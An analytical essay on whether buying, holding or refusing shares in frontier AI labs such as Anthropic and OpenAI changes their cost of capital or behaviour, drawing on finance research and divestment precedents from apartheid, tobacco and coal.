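How much one investor can move a share price is an empirical question, but the answer applies to selling as well as buying. An investor who says that buying listed shares doesn't help a lab must also accept that selling them doesn't harm it.

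### Does holding shares need its own defence?

Someone might inherit $100 million of shares in the invented lab and fear that its work will end in disaster. The heir has never paid the lab or anyone else for the shares, so nobody is accusing the heir of funding the lab, and the defence that "someone else would have funded it" is irrelevant.

A version of the replaceability defence works almost perfectly against the complaint that the heir is supporting the lab by keeping the shares. Somebody has to own each share unless the company buys it back and cancels it, so if the heir sells, another owner is certain to take their place. An investor who uses this defence for a primary purchase is only guessing what others would have done. The only causal question is how the heir's choice affects the share price. Holding a share keeps it off the market, just as buying one takes it off, so holding supports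 the price about as much as buying does.

However, holders also profit from the lab's growth, and that needs a different answer. An investor who bought $100 million of Anthropic's shares at $83 had gained about $46 million by 3 December. If that investor thinks the company imposed a serious risk on the public in order to grow, it is at least odd for them to keep the whole gain because another shareholder would have kept it instead. Selling would stop them from profiting further, but they would still have the $46 million. This complaint applies to second-hand buyers and heirs as much as to the people who funded the lab. The natural response is to give some of the gain away or spend it on reducing the risk.

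Some shareholders can also vote, so they still have choices to make after buying. But the chip and cloud companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately received a class that normally carries no vote, according to Anthropic's registration statement. People who invest through a pooled vehicle may have no vote either. One person who turned down an invitation to Anthropic's first round recalled that the manager of the vehicle, who was not known for worrying about AI risk, would have cast all its investors' votes.

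## Can one investor's refusal raise a lab's cost of capital?

A company's cost of capital is the return it must offer investors to raise money. If enough people refuse to hold a lab's shares, the lab may have to offer everyone else a higher return, and some of its plans may no longer be worth funding. A refusal could therefore hold the lab back even if other investors bought every share. Economists have modelled this effect since at least 2001, mostly for polluting companies. Their estimates of how much a large group of investors can raise the cost of capital differ by a factor of ten or more, but by any of them a single investor with $100 million would have very little effect.

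### Additionality

In *How Investors Can (and Can't) Create Social Value*, Brest, Gilson and Wolfson (2018) say that an investment has additionality if it makes a company produce more of some outcome than it would have with money from investors who care only about returns. The investment can do this by supplying more capital than those investors would have, or cheaper capital.

An investor's refusal has a financial effect on a company only if the company cannot replace the money at the same cost. If it can, the investor has a portfolio that fits their values and the company carries on as before, unless the refusal influences customers, staff or regulators.

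Brest and his co-authors think that buying or selling shares in public markets "virtually never" passes the test. They again rely on the efficient-market argument that if ethical investors push a share price up or down, investors who care only about money will trade the other way until the price returns to its earlier level. Ethical investors could overcome this effect if they had enough money, but the essay cites an estimate that investors who aim to change what companies do hold less than 0.1% of the market.

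According to the essay, an investor is more likely to make a difference in private companies, where information spreads less widely, shares are hard to trade, and short-selling (selling borrowed shares) is rare. The investor can do this by accepting a lower return than others would, or by knowing something that others have missed.

Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, thinks its founders might have got a better price from venture funds, so by his own account he was not subsidising them. But he had worried about powerful AI for years, so he may well have taken a new lab's prospects more seriously than most venture funds did in 2021. If so, his money had more additionality than he believes.

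### Why the remaining investors want more

Bargain-hunters will buy shares that others shun, but perhaps only at a discount. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner explained why in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001), using a model that many later papers build on. Suppose ten equal investors each own a tenth of a company, and two of them sell out on principle. The other eight must now own an eighth each, which is 25% more than before. They will accept the extra risk only if the shares are cheaper, which gives them a higher expected return on each dollar and so raises the company's cost of capital.

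A polluter will clean up to escape this penalty if the penalty costs more than the clean-up. Heinkel and colleagues found that, with inputs they considered realistic, investors controlling more than 20% of funds would have to shun polluters before any polluter reformed. At the time, investors who shunned polluters controlled at most 10%.

### An estimate below one basis point

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, reduced this mechanism to a short formula. When some investors shun a group of companies, those companies' cost of capital rises, relative to that of other companies, by approximately

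M × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

M is the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of a safe asset, and V is the shunned companies' share of the stock market's value. Berk and van Binsbergen set M at 6% and V at 27%, the share of a broad US index that a well-known "socially responsible" version leaves out.

The fraction of wealth held by investors who shun these companies is γ. The calculation uses 2%, the share of mutual-fund money in ethical funds. Dividing γ by 1 − γ gives the amount these investors hold for each dollar held by other investors.

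Finally, ρ is the correlation between the returns on shunned and acceptable companies, which was 0.93 over five years. A correlation of 1 would mean that they moved in lockstep. This input matters a great deal because an investor can swap one group of shares for another without taking on much new risk if the two rise and fall almost together, and so needs little persuading.

The result is 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or $440,000 a year on $10 billion of capital. Some industry groups claim that a third of all money is invested by ethical criteria, but even if that is right, the effect is less than 11 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that ethical investors would need to hold more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. At 80%, ethical investors hold four dollars for every dollar held by others, and the formula gives a little under 0.9 percentage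 points.

When companies joined the ethical index, their share prices rose by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from zero.

Berk and van Binsbergen come close to endorsing the investor's defence when they discuss new shares. They think refusing to fund a profitable project changes little, because plenty of other investors will step in. The formula does not establish this, because it assumes that everyone who doesn't object to a company is free to buy more of it.

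### Markets that absorb money badly

Many investors are not free to move money between assets when prices change. Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, point out that a fund that must keep all its money in shares cannot sell them for bonds when shares look expensive. A fund that must keep 80% in shares has little more freedom. Hedge funds could take the other side of a trade, but they hold less than 5% of the market and tend to cut back in bad times.

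When few investors respond to small price changes, a purchase or sale can move the price a lot. Gabaix and Koijen estimated the size of this effect from large institutions' trades, using only the part that common trends couldn't explain. They found that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of the stock market by about $5, with estimates ranging from $3 to $8. Most standard models predict an effect about a hundred times smaller. The higher prices also seem to last, which matters to a company that won't sell new shares for another year.

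An investor who avoids one lab and buys other shares instead has not taken money out of the stock market, so the $5 figure does not apply directly. Shares in one company are a closer substitute for shares in another than for bonds. Recent studies put the elasticity of demand for a single company's shares at about 1, meaning that investors want 1% fewer shares when the price rises by 1%. An investor who withholds $100 million from a company would therefore reduce its market value by roughly $100 million.

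Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, applied similar reasoning to the Berk and van Binsbergen estimate. Index funds hold every company in proportion to its size, so they don't buy more of a polluter when ethical funds sell it. Only active investors buy the extra shares, and there may be few of them. In the paper's model, ethical investors gradually drop the dirtiest tenth of 500 companies.

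When ethical investors make up 5% of the market and half of the other money is active, the dirtiest companies' cost of capital rises by 1 to 2 basis points. When ethical investors make up 15% and only a tenth of the other money is active, it rises by 18 to 24 basis points and their share prices fall by 3% to 6%. If ethical investors reach 30%, it rises by 41 to 49 basis points.

The higher figures depend on treating many professional stock-pickers as passive because they stay close to an index or rarely trade. That seems reasonable, although nobody knows the true proportion. Company size also affects the result, which is relevant to a lab worth $1 trillion. In one version of the model, the largest of the dirtiest companies fell in price two to three times as much as in the main results.

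### One refusal in the invented case

In the invented round, the lab sells shares at a fixed price and has 500 more orders than it needs, so one refusal would not change the price. A refusal would have a better chance of mattering if the lab's shares traded freely, so suppose they do, in a stock market worth $50 trillion (roughly the size of the US market in 2021). The lab makes up 2% of that market. An investor with $5 billion, or 0.01% of the market's wealth, would hold $100 million of the lab if they owned every company in proportion to its market value.

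A single lab is also a riskier holding than a broad collection of polluters. Suppose its returns have a correlation of only 0.5 with those of other companies and are three times as volatile as the market's. The full version of Berk and van Binsbergen's formula multiplies the result by the square of that ratio, which is 9. They could leave this out because their shunned companies were about as volatile as the market. The investor's refusal then raises the lab's cost of capital by

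6% × 2% × 0.0001 × 0.75 × 9 ≈ 0.008 basis points

The table compares this with the other approaches. It converts price changes into yearly returns on the assumption that a 1% lower share price corresponds to a yearly return 0.04 percentage points higher.

| Assumption about other investors | Rise in cost of capital, basis points | Yearly cost on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All of them can buy more (Berk and van Binsbergen) | 0.008 | $8,000 |
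| Active investors hold only a tenth of all wealth (as in Cheng and colleagues) | 0.08 | $80,000 |
| Elasticity of 1, as for a typical single company | 0.04 | $40,000 |
| Elasticity of 0.2, as for the whole stock market (Gabaix and Koijen) | 0.2 | $200,000 |

The last row is a generous estimate of the refuser's effect, because it assumes that investors have no closer substitutes for the lab than they have for the stock market as a whole. Even so, OpenAI's operating losses come to $200,000 about every two minutes.

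A large group could do much more. Under the same assumptions about the lab, to raise its cost of capital by one percentage point, investors holding roughly 55% of the market's wealth would have to refuse if everyone else could buy more. If active investors held only a tenth of all wealth, about 12% might be enough. These figures are rough because the formula becomes less accurate for large groups. But the disagreement among economists matters to anyone organising a boycott, while it makes almost no practical difference to an investor acting alone.

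### How labs differ from polluters

A fund that sells its shares in an oil company can buy shares in hundreds of other companies with similar returns, but an investor who wants shares in a leading AI lab has only a few labs to choose from. Refusing to invest therefore affects a lab's cost of capital more than an oil company's, because the investors who buy the refused shares can't easily offset the risk elsewhere. The small number of labs also helps explain why so many investors want those shares when they expect AI to do well.

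Investors who shun one lab on safety grounds may shun them all, which would increase the effect further. Cheng and colleagues found a similar increase when they added a risk that hits all heavy polluters together, such as a sudden change in climate policy. The remaining investors then had to hold more of their money in companies that would fail at the same time. When the shared risk was large, the cost of capital rose by 93 to 136 basis points, compared with 18 to 24 without it. AI labs surely share risks too, since a collapse in demand for AI or a strict new law would hurt all of them.

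In private rounds, by contrast, a few investors negotiate the price. If the lead investor pulls out, its replacement may offer less, and the others in the round will also pay the lower price. If the invented lab's valuation fell by 5%, raising the same $10 billion would cost its existing owners about $500 million in extra dilution. A lead investor can therefore affect the lab's cost of capital far more than the table suggests, but one of a hundred equal buyers has no such influence.

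Labs also need very large sums, which weakens the claim that other investors will always step in. Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion tried to raise $300 billion by issuing a fifth more shares. With an elasticity of 1, the price would have to fall by about a sixth to attract enough buyers, unless the lab's plans for the money impressed them. By then the lab would already have sold shares to its keenest investors, and each of the others would be harder to replace.

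Reform is the hardest part of the pollution models to apply to AI labs. Dangl, Halling and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Social Preferences*, warn that a small difference in the cost of capital does not prove that investors have little influence. In their model, polluters can pay to switch to clean technology. As investors become stricter, more companies switch, which keeps share prices from moving very far apart. However, companies delay switching if investors' scruples might fade.

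For this to work, the lab must be able to make a change that it can accept and that investors would reward. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also read its central business plan as using AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this. A lab might well admit more evaluators to win back a tenth of its potential investors, but it would be much less likely to give up its central plan for them. One investor who stays away without naming any condition gives the lab no reason to do either.

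### Is money what limits a lab?

A higher cost of capital matters only if it changes what the lab does. In theory, a company goes ahead with a project when the expected return exceeds its cost of capital. Suppose the invented lab could spend $10 billion on a data centre and expected to earn $2 billion a year from it indefinitely, a return of 20%. If its cost of capital rose from 15% to 16%, it would still build the data centre. It would drop only projects with expected returns between 15% and 16%, and nobody can forecast an AI lab's returns that precisely.

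A lab may also be unable to turn money into computing straight away, because chip factories take years to build and a data centre needs a site and a lot of electricity. While chips or electricity are the bottleneck, an extra $100 million will go unspent or push up the price of existing chips. Losing $100 million would leave the lab with about as much computing as before.

Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position in the autumn of 2026. Before its listing added to its reserves, it still had most of the money it had ever raised, and by Mowshowitz's count it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Rijo reported that it spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which suggests it wanted capacity sooner than its long-term contracts would provide it. Raising $100 million less would have left it with a slightly smaller bank balance.

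But cash can be useful before it is spent, because suppliers are more willing to reserve years of computing for a customer that can clearly pay. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing than it has already committed to buy. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time while these commitments are largely fixed, so a fall in demand would squeeze the company's margins. Dina reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called compute "the deepest business dilemma". Chips and power may limit Anthropic this year, and money may do so in a few years, especially if sales disappoint.

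When chips are scarce across the industry, even a boycott that cuts a lab's budget may not reduce total computing, because another lab can buy the chips the first gives up. The boycott would then mainly change which lab trains the larger model, and that would be an improvement only if the second lab were more careful than the first.

Money is a tighter limit at OpenAI, which was losing about $150 million a day and could not fill its round at the end of 2026. An investor who refused to put in $100 million would have withheld enough to cover about 16 hours of losses. That refusal alone is very unlikely to have changed what OpenAI built, though the whole $9 billion shortfall might have.

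## What have divestment campaigns changed?

Investors have often acted together to achieve what one investor's refusal cannot. Divestment means selling, or refusing to buy, a company's securities for ethical or political reasons. Campaigners have urged it against companies in apartheid South Africa, tobacco companies, arms makers and fossil-fuel producers. A campaign might lower a company's share price, reduce the money it can raise or change how it behaves, but one of these effects can occur without the others. A cigarette maker whose share price has fallen can go on selling cigarettes, and a coal company that can't borrow may keep its dirtiest plant running because it can't afford a cleaner one.

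### Share prices

The most famous divestment campaign is probably the one against apartheid, which seems to have had almost no effect on share prices. Its supporters pressed American institutions to sell shares in companies that did business in South Africa. According to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*, about 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the 1980s.

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, looked for an effect with an event study, which compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return expected from the market's movement at the time. If the market rises by 1% and a company that usually moves with it falls by 2%, the method attributes a 3% fall to the news. This part of the research covered ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South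 Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008).

Political pressure and companies' withdrawals from South Africa had little visible effect on the value of the companies involved or on South Africa's financial markets. Teoh and colleagues suggested that the boycott mainly "reallocated shares and operations from 'socially responsible' to more indifferent investors and countries". An investor in a frontier lab who says that someone else would have bought the shares is making much the same point.

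But these companies had so little business in South Africa that any effect on their share prices would have been small. If a company earns 1% of its profits in a country and gives up that business for nothing, it loses about 1% of its value, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's price movement. Frontier AI is almost all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business, so the South African result is a poor guide to what a boycott would do to their shares.

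Tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies are a better test, because investors object to their main product. In *The price of sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) found that pension plans and other institutions under social pressure held fewer of these companies' shares than mutual funds and hedge funds did. They also compared the companies' returns from 1926 to 2006 with those of similar businesses, such as food, soft-drink and entertainment companies. The tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares returned 2.5% more a year after adjustment for risk, according to NYU Stern's *New Study Finds That Investors Gain 2.5% a Year*.

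If investors' scruples explained the whole gap, they would have raised these companies' cost of capital by 250 basis points, or $250 million a year on $10 billion of capital. That is several times the 41 to 49 basis points that Cheng and colleagues calculated for a boycott by 30% of the market.

Scruples probably explain only part of it. Hong and Kacperczyk noted that these companies also face a greater risk of lawsuits, and even an investor with no scruples would want compensation for that risk. Investors may also have underestimated how long smokers would keep buying cigarettes. A study of seven Asia-Pacific markets found only limited support for the idea that social norms explain the pattern.

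Whatever the cause, investors who kept their tobacco shares did well. If ordinary shares return 8% a year, an extra 2.5 percentage points a year leaves an investor with 58% more money after 20 years. Unlike a frontier lab that relies on selling new shares, the tobacco companies had little reason to care about a low share price while cigarettes brought in more cash than they needed.

### Loans

Research on coal offers better evidence that refusing finance can hold a company back. In *Measurement and effects of bank exit policies*, Green and Vallee (2025) studied what happened after banks adopted policies against financing coal. Simply comparing coal companies before and after would be misleading, because coal was already declining in many countries and banks may have dropped borrowers that were failing anyway.

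Green and Vallee dealt with this by using existing ties between companies and banks, a method also described in their earlier draft, *Can Finance Save the World?* (2023). They scored the strictness of each bank's policy, recorded when it began, and worked out how exposed each coal company was to these policies through the banks it already borrowed from. If a company whose bank adopts a strict policy then borrows less and closes more plants than a similar company whose bank does nothing, the policy is a likely cause. The comparison could still mislead if the strict banks happened to lend mainly where coal had worse prospects for other reasons.

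Companies whose banks pulled out struggled to replace the money and were more likely to retire their coal plants. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that this cut emissions from energy production by 0.62 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a little under 2% of one year's emissions from the world's energy use. In a 2024 draft, Green and Vallee had estimated a cut of about a billion tonnes, so the exact size is uncertain.

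Bank policies don't always work. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) examined policies against lending to companies that mine coal by removing mountaintops. Because banks introduced these policies at different times, they could compare banks that already had one with banks that did not yet. On average, the policies made no meaningful difference to lending or mining. Larger banks, banks under media pressure and banks in the affected states were more likely to cut their loans. Haushalter and colleagues suspect that banks announced the policies because they were under pressure and wanted to look greener.

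The two results are compatible if many promises are weak. Green and Vallee found that the promises differ greatly in strictness, and a bank whose promise has enough loopholes can go on lending to the same mines.

A coal company's lender is harder to replace than its shareholders. A fund that sells existing shares takes no cash from the company, but if a bank won't renew a loan, the company has to find the money by the date it falls due. A new bank would have to study the company's accounts, permits and power contracts, which the old bank already knew well. Other banks may also be adopting policies against such loans, which would leave fewer likely replacements.

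A higher return doesn't solve the problem as easily for loans as for shares. Someone who buys unpopular shares at a discount can make a large profit if the company recovers, but a lender receives only the agreed interest. To earn 3% on average, a bank must charge about 6% if the borrower has a 3% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. If the chance is 10%, the bank must charge about 14%. Higher interest also makes default more likely, so if the risk is high enough, the bank prefers not to lend at any interest rate.

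South Africa's history supports the distinction. In 1985, the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. Within weeks, the government suspended repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. The banks' fear of losing money probably mattered at least as much as their objections to apartheid, but the withdrawal of loans caused a crisis that the sale of shares had not.

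### What companies do when money costs more

Even a campaign that raises companies' cost of capital can increase the harm it is meant to reduce. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) found that "green" companies barely improved their environmental impact when capital became cheaper, while "brown" companies polluted considerably more when it became more expensive.

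When a polluter's cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions rose by 6.2 tonnes for every $1 million of sales, according to the website Evidence Investor. With two other measures of the cost of capital, the increase was four to five tonnes. A likely reason is that cutting emissions requires spending now for a later benefit, so a cement maker that can't afford a new kiln, for example, keeps using the old one.

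Polluters can also cut their emissions by far more. The average high-emitting company emits 257 times as much per dollar of sales as the average low-emitting one. An insurer that halves its emissions therefore prevents less pollution than a similarly sized cement maker would by cutting its own by 0.2%. Hartzmark and Shue complain that investors who look at percentage cuts reward the insurer for a trivial improvement and give the cement maker little reason to change.

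This finding and the coal-plant closures can both be true, because a company whose sales fall faster than its emissions pollutes less in total but more per dollar of sales. Hartzmark and Shue's figures also describe what tends to happen when capital becomes more expensive for any reason. A boycott that cuts a company off from capital completely might have a different effect from a small rise in its costs.

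With less money, a frontier lab might train a smaller model, which would probably reduce the danger. But it might also cut safety research and testing that bring in no revenue, or release a model early to impress its remaining investors. Training a smaller model seems more likely if the lab loses a large part of its funding, because computing is its biggest expense, while a slightly higher cost of capital might only make the lab hurry.

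### Stigma

Most of a divestment campaign's effect may have little to do with money. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) compared the early fossil-fuel campaign with older ones against tobacco, apartheid, armaments, gambling and pornography. By then, the fossil-fuel campaign had attracted 41 institutions, according to Mongabay's *Divestment campaign could cause considerable damage to fossil fuel industry* (2013). Fossil-fuel companies made up only about 2% to 3% of college endowments and 2% to 5% of public pension funds, so these institutions had little to sell.

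Ansar and colleagues expected the campaigns to have only a small direct effect on share prices and fundraising, but thought that damage to the companies' reputations could cost them far more. A company with a bad reputation may struggle to recruit staff or win contracts, and politicians have less to lose by regulating it. Caldecott, one of the three researchers, told Mongabay that divestment campaigners had successfully lobbied for restrictive laws in every case they had reviewed. *A New Study on the Fossil Fuel Industry* (Matthews, 2013) cites their report's point that the belief that a carbon tax is coming can by itself reduce demand for fossil fuels, before any law passes.

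A perfect record in a handful of famous campaigns is weaker evidence than it sounds, because campaigns that achieved nothing are easy to forget, and public anger can produce both a boycott and a law without the boycott causing the law. The US Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986, over President Reagan's veto, after years of protest by students, churches and unions. University divestment was part of that protest, but it is hard to say how much it added.

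Frontier labs may be unusually exposed to stigma. Matthews quotes the report's warning that stigma is worse for companies whose rhetoric looks "insincere" because they say one thing and do another. A company that tells investors its product might cause human extinction and then asks them for money to build it invites that accusation. Anthropic would answer that less careful companies would build it anyway, which the public may or may not accept.

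Stigma also weakens the investor's defence, because a replacement buyer supplies the money without cancelling the public criticism. If a well-known fund had announced in November that it would not buy Anthropic's shares on safety grounds, another investor would have taken its place at $83, but newspapers would still have reported the announcement. The effect would probably have been small unless others joined in, and an investor who declines quietly has no such effect.

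### Leaving or voting

Investors can refuse to own a company, which economists call exit, or buy shares and vote to change it, which they call voice. Consumers seem to like exit. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales report in *Exit vs. Voice* (2020) that 38% of Americans were boycotting at least one company. Their later paper, *Exit versus Voice* (2022), uses a mathematical model to show that voting can achieve more than exit with much less altruism.

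Suppose the invented lab's shareholders vote on a safety measure that would reduce the lab's value by $10 billion but spare the public $50 billion of expected harm. The investor who owns 0.01% of the lab would lose $1 million, while other people, including the other shareholders, would gain a net $40 billion. If this investor thinks their vote might decide the matter, they should vote for the measure as long as they value a dollar to other people at more than 0.0025 cents, as almost anyone with a conscience would.

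Staying out is much less attractive. The investor gives up what may be a very good investment, and the lab is barely affected because others buy the shares. Only someone who cared a great deal about other people would stay out for the sake of its effect on the lab. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, while exit does so only if everyone is significantly responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, exit works better, because the responsible minority would lose every vote but can still raise the cost of capital a little.

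The result depends on shareholders being able to change the outcome of a vote, and outside holders can't outvote Anthropic's founders. The founders should pass the conscience test too. In the hypothetical vote, a founder with 1% of the lab would lose $100 million, but would still favour the measure if they valued a dollar to others at more than a quarter of a cent to themselves. If founders who care about the public still reject such a measure, they probably doubt that it would reduce the harm, perhaps because a rival not bound by it would carry on. Giving other shareholders more votes would not settle that disagreement.

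In *Exit or Voice?*, Saint-Jean (2025) tested both strategies on American companies, classifying mutual funds by what they held and how they voted. Voice was generally effective, especially when directors were up for re-election. The threat of exit worked mainly where the chief executive's own wealth depended heavily on the company's performance. Saint-Jean attributes these results to executives' concern for their careers. Lab heads often own many shares, which would make them sensitive to a falling price, but those with secure control have less reason to fear for their jobs.

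Investors can also combine the two strategies by selling only their shares in a harmful industry's laggards. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2023) call this tilting in *Socially Responsible Divestment*. An oil company can't attract ethical funds by improving if it expects them to exclude it regardless, but it has a reason to take a particular step if the funds will buy shares in any oil company that does.

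In Edmans and colleagues' model, a ready supply of bargain-hunting replacement buyers weakens exclusion, which makes tilting more effective by comparison. They also found that an investor who cares partly about profit is more likely to tilt than one who cares only about reducing harm.

Tilting also has problems, which the model in another version of *Socially Responsible Divestment* shows more strongly. Rewarding a company for reform helps it expand, and the growth may do more harm than the reform prevents. The investor must also be willing to buy if the company reforms. The company has no reason to believe that promise from someone who fears the industry too much to buy even then, such as an investor who thinks every frontier lab is likely to end in disaster.

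The investor must also be able to tell which companies are the laggards. *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* (Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes and colleagues, 2026) points out that investors have no common way to compare how trustworthy AI companies are. It is much easier for an outsider to check whether a lab publishes a safety policy than whether that policy would stop a dangerous model.

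### Institutional investors and AI in 2026

The large investors that have taken a public position on AI have tended to try to influence companies rather than divest. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) describes how the first institutions to respond to AI risks have written voting guidelines, set expectations for companies and held talks with them. In October 2026, a coalition of investors with more than $11 trillion in assets published joint expectations on AI governance. Caldecott summarised the coalition's expectations as published principles and policies, board oversight, evidence that companies follow their policies, and impact assessments.

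These demands concern how a company runs itself and don't limit what it builds, so a lab could meet all of them and still train a model that many of its own staff consider too dangerous. Caldecott called the statement important but noted that it takes no position on questions that divide investors, such as whether the most capable models should be open. At a large conference of responsible investors that month, Caldecott heard many calls for AI policies but very little about what those policies should contain.

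The October coalition closely resembles one that the World Benchmarking Alliance (2025) organises, and may be the same group. By November 2025 the Alliance's coalition had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion, and it had been approaching technology companies since 2022. Its 2024 statement (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2024) had already asked companies to explain how they apply their principles and assess the effects on human rights. Of the 76 companies it contacted, 52 replied. But Sustainable Investor reported that the big American cloud companies largely avoided talking to it, and companies of that kind are among the labs' most important backers.

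Some shareholders have gone further and filed formal proposals. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* lists proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle that ask how much revenue AI brings in and how much revenue the companies would need for a competitive return. The group mentions that the labs acknowledge a possibly existential risk, but these proposals are about wasted money. They could still affect safety, since a company that has to admit to poor returns might spend less on AI.

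Some investors may exclude frontier labs. Caldecott noted that an investor's beliefs about AI can rule a company out, and described one typical outlook that puts the risks of catastrophe and loss of control first. But if any funds stayed out of Anthropic's listing on principle, they were too few to leave it short of buyers. Institutions that own the Nasdaq-100 through an index fund will soon hold Anthropic anyway, unless they switch to a version that excludes it.

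### How close are the precedents?

Of these cases, the coal companies raise money most like the labs do. Both need large sums long before their projects pay off, and both can depend on a few financiers who know them well. In its early 2026 funding round, OpenAI relied on Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank much as a coal company relies on its banks. An investor who is one of a hundred equal participants in an oversubscribed round is more like a university selling oil shares.

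The comparison with coal fails because expected returns differ. Banks were leaving coal as it lost customers to gas, wind and solar power, so other lenders had little reason to replace them. By contrast, AI attracted 61% of all venture capital in 2025, according to Caira and colleagues. Amazon and Nvidia also profit from selling computing to the labs, which gives them a reason to keep investing that most coal lenders lacked.

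Reducing the harm from AI also depends more on what competitors do. Closing a coal plant prevents most of its future emissions even if the plant next door stays open. Slowing one lab by six months may achieve little if a rival is only a month behind and will build the same dangerous system. But if all the leading labs slowed down and used the time to learn how to control their models, the benefit could far exceed that of any coal campaign.

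Tobacco may be the better political precedent, because stigma and regulation probably did more to restrain the industry than expensive capital did. But cigarette makers spent decades denying that their product was deadly, while the heads of frontier labs publicly warn about the dangers of theirs. Those warnings make the campaigners' case easier. They may also protect the labs, if people come to see them as the responsible ones and worry more about whoever would replace them.

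State-owned companies control about 35% of the world's potential oil production to 2050, and investors can't divest from that share because they don't own it. The leading American AI labs have so far operated without state ownership, but a boycott large enough to leave them short of money might persuade a government that sees AI as vital to national security to fund them itself.

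## Can a respected investor bring in other money and staff?

A replacement investor can supply the same cash but may not bring the same reputation. When somebody known for worrying about AI puts money into a lab, engineers and other backers may conclude that the lab is safe enough to join or fund. Economists use the term "crowding in" when one investor's participation leads others to commit money or work they would otherwise have withheld. An investor can help a lab in this way even if someone else would have supplied the same money.

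### Wei Dai's refusal

In 2021, Anthropic invited Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money and for his writing on decision theory, to join its first funding round, which he recalls valued the company at $1 billion. He declined because he did not want to contribute to the risk of human extinction. He was mainly concerned that having his name among the investors would signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. Anthropic had invited a number of people from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, where the dangers of AI had long been a common topic, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement.

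Dai did consider a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted safety-minded people to hold it to account. But he would have invested through a pooled vehicle that gave him no vote. Anthropic told him this was common among start-ups. He agreed but was not reassured, since such a vehicle can also let its members direct their own votes. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour.

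Dai based his view of Amodei's approach to safety on a private document Amodei had written, and he thought discussing it in public would be bad manners. The earliest public mention of his refusal that he could find dates from 2023, so for about two years he had withheld an endorsement without warning anybody. When someone later asked whether he regretted missing a 350-fold gain, Dai said no, partly because he finds it hard to identify people he could fund without making things worse.

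### Could he have invested and objected?

One commenter told Dai that it would have been fine to invest and say publicly that he was not endorsing the company. His money would have been trivial compared with Anthropic's other funding. The founders would have become just as rich without it, and hardly any other investor would have asked whether he had taken part.

The commenter is probably right about Dai's money, but the argument doesn't address his worry about endorsement, because the value of his endorsement doesn't depend on how much he invests. The commenter also considered only other investors, when the people most likely to care about Dai's opinion were prospective employees.

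Another commenter disagreed with this reply, arguing that early investors are much harder to replace than later ones, and that most of Anthropic's early staff had joined because people concerned with safety seemed to endorse it. If so, a very large part of the company's value depended on that endorsement. The commenter also doubted that anyone could denounce a company and remain welcome as an investor, and thought that owning a stake pressures people to keep quiet. Still, the commenter allowed that at least one investor in Anthropic may have made the right choice.

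The point about early money is true of the lead backer, who would have been hard to replace in full. It is less convincing for someone invited to put in a small part of the round, which the larger backers could easily have covered. So the case against a small early investor depends mostly on the recruits.

No survey shows why Anthropic's first employees joined, and "most" may be too strong. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* claims that dozens of people work on making Anthropic's models more capable who would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If that is even roughly right, Anthropic's reputation for safety has brought it staff its rivals could not have hired. But Samin attributes this to what Anthropic says in public. Investors' names may have contributed little, especially since many founders were already well known in the field.

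Tallinn finds it plausible that pointing to "aligned" investors helped with the first hires, but says the effect is unclear to him. The risk of signalling approval also made him hesitate, and he discussed it at the time with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent critics of the race to build advanced AI. Looking back, he does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

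Outsiders did notice the names. In the week Anthropic launched, Thoughts in Between's *TiB 167* told its readers, who included entrepreneurs and investors, that Moskovitz and Tallinn were unsurprising backers for a company devoted to AI safety. This suggests the names fitted the way the company described itself, though the newsletter had already accepted that description for other reasons.

One of Tallinn's critics suggested that investors with doubts should publish them before they buy, so that engineers thinking of applying would know what to watch for. That would be better than silence, but an engineer who reads "this lab may be dangerous, and I have bought shares in it" could reasonably give more weight to the purchase than to the warning.

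### Do names attract staff?

The best evidence comes from an experiment on AngelList Talent, a site where start-ups advertise jobs. *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation* (Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) analyses the results. For two months in 2020, the site showed a randomly chosen half of its users a badge, such as "Same Investor as Amazon", on jobs at companies with a top venture investor. Separately, half the users saw a "Recently Funded" badge on companies that had raised money in the past six months. Because only some users saw each badge, the researchers could compare interest in the same company with and without it.

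Among 8,187 job seekers, the top-investor badge made people 30% more likely to click on a job and 67% more likely to apply, though both rates were low to begin with. The "Recently Funded" badge had no significant effect. Job seekers apparently cared who had funded a company, not whether it had just received money. But far fewer companies qualified for the "Recently Funded" badge, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

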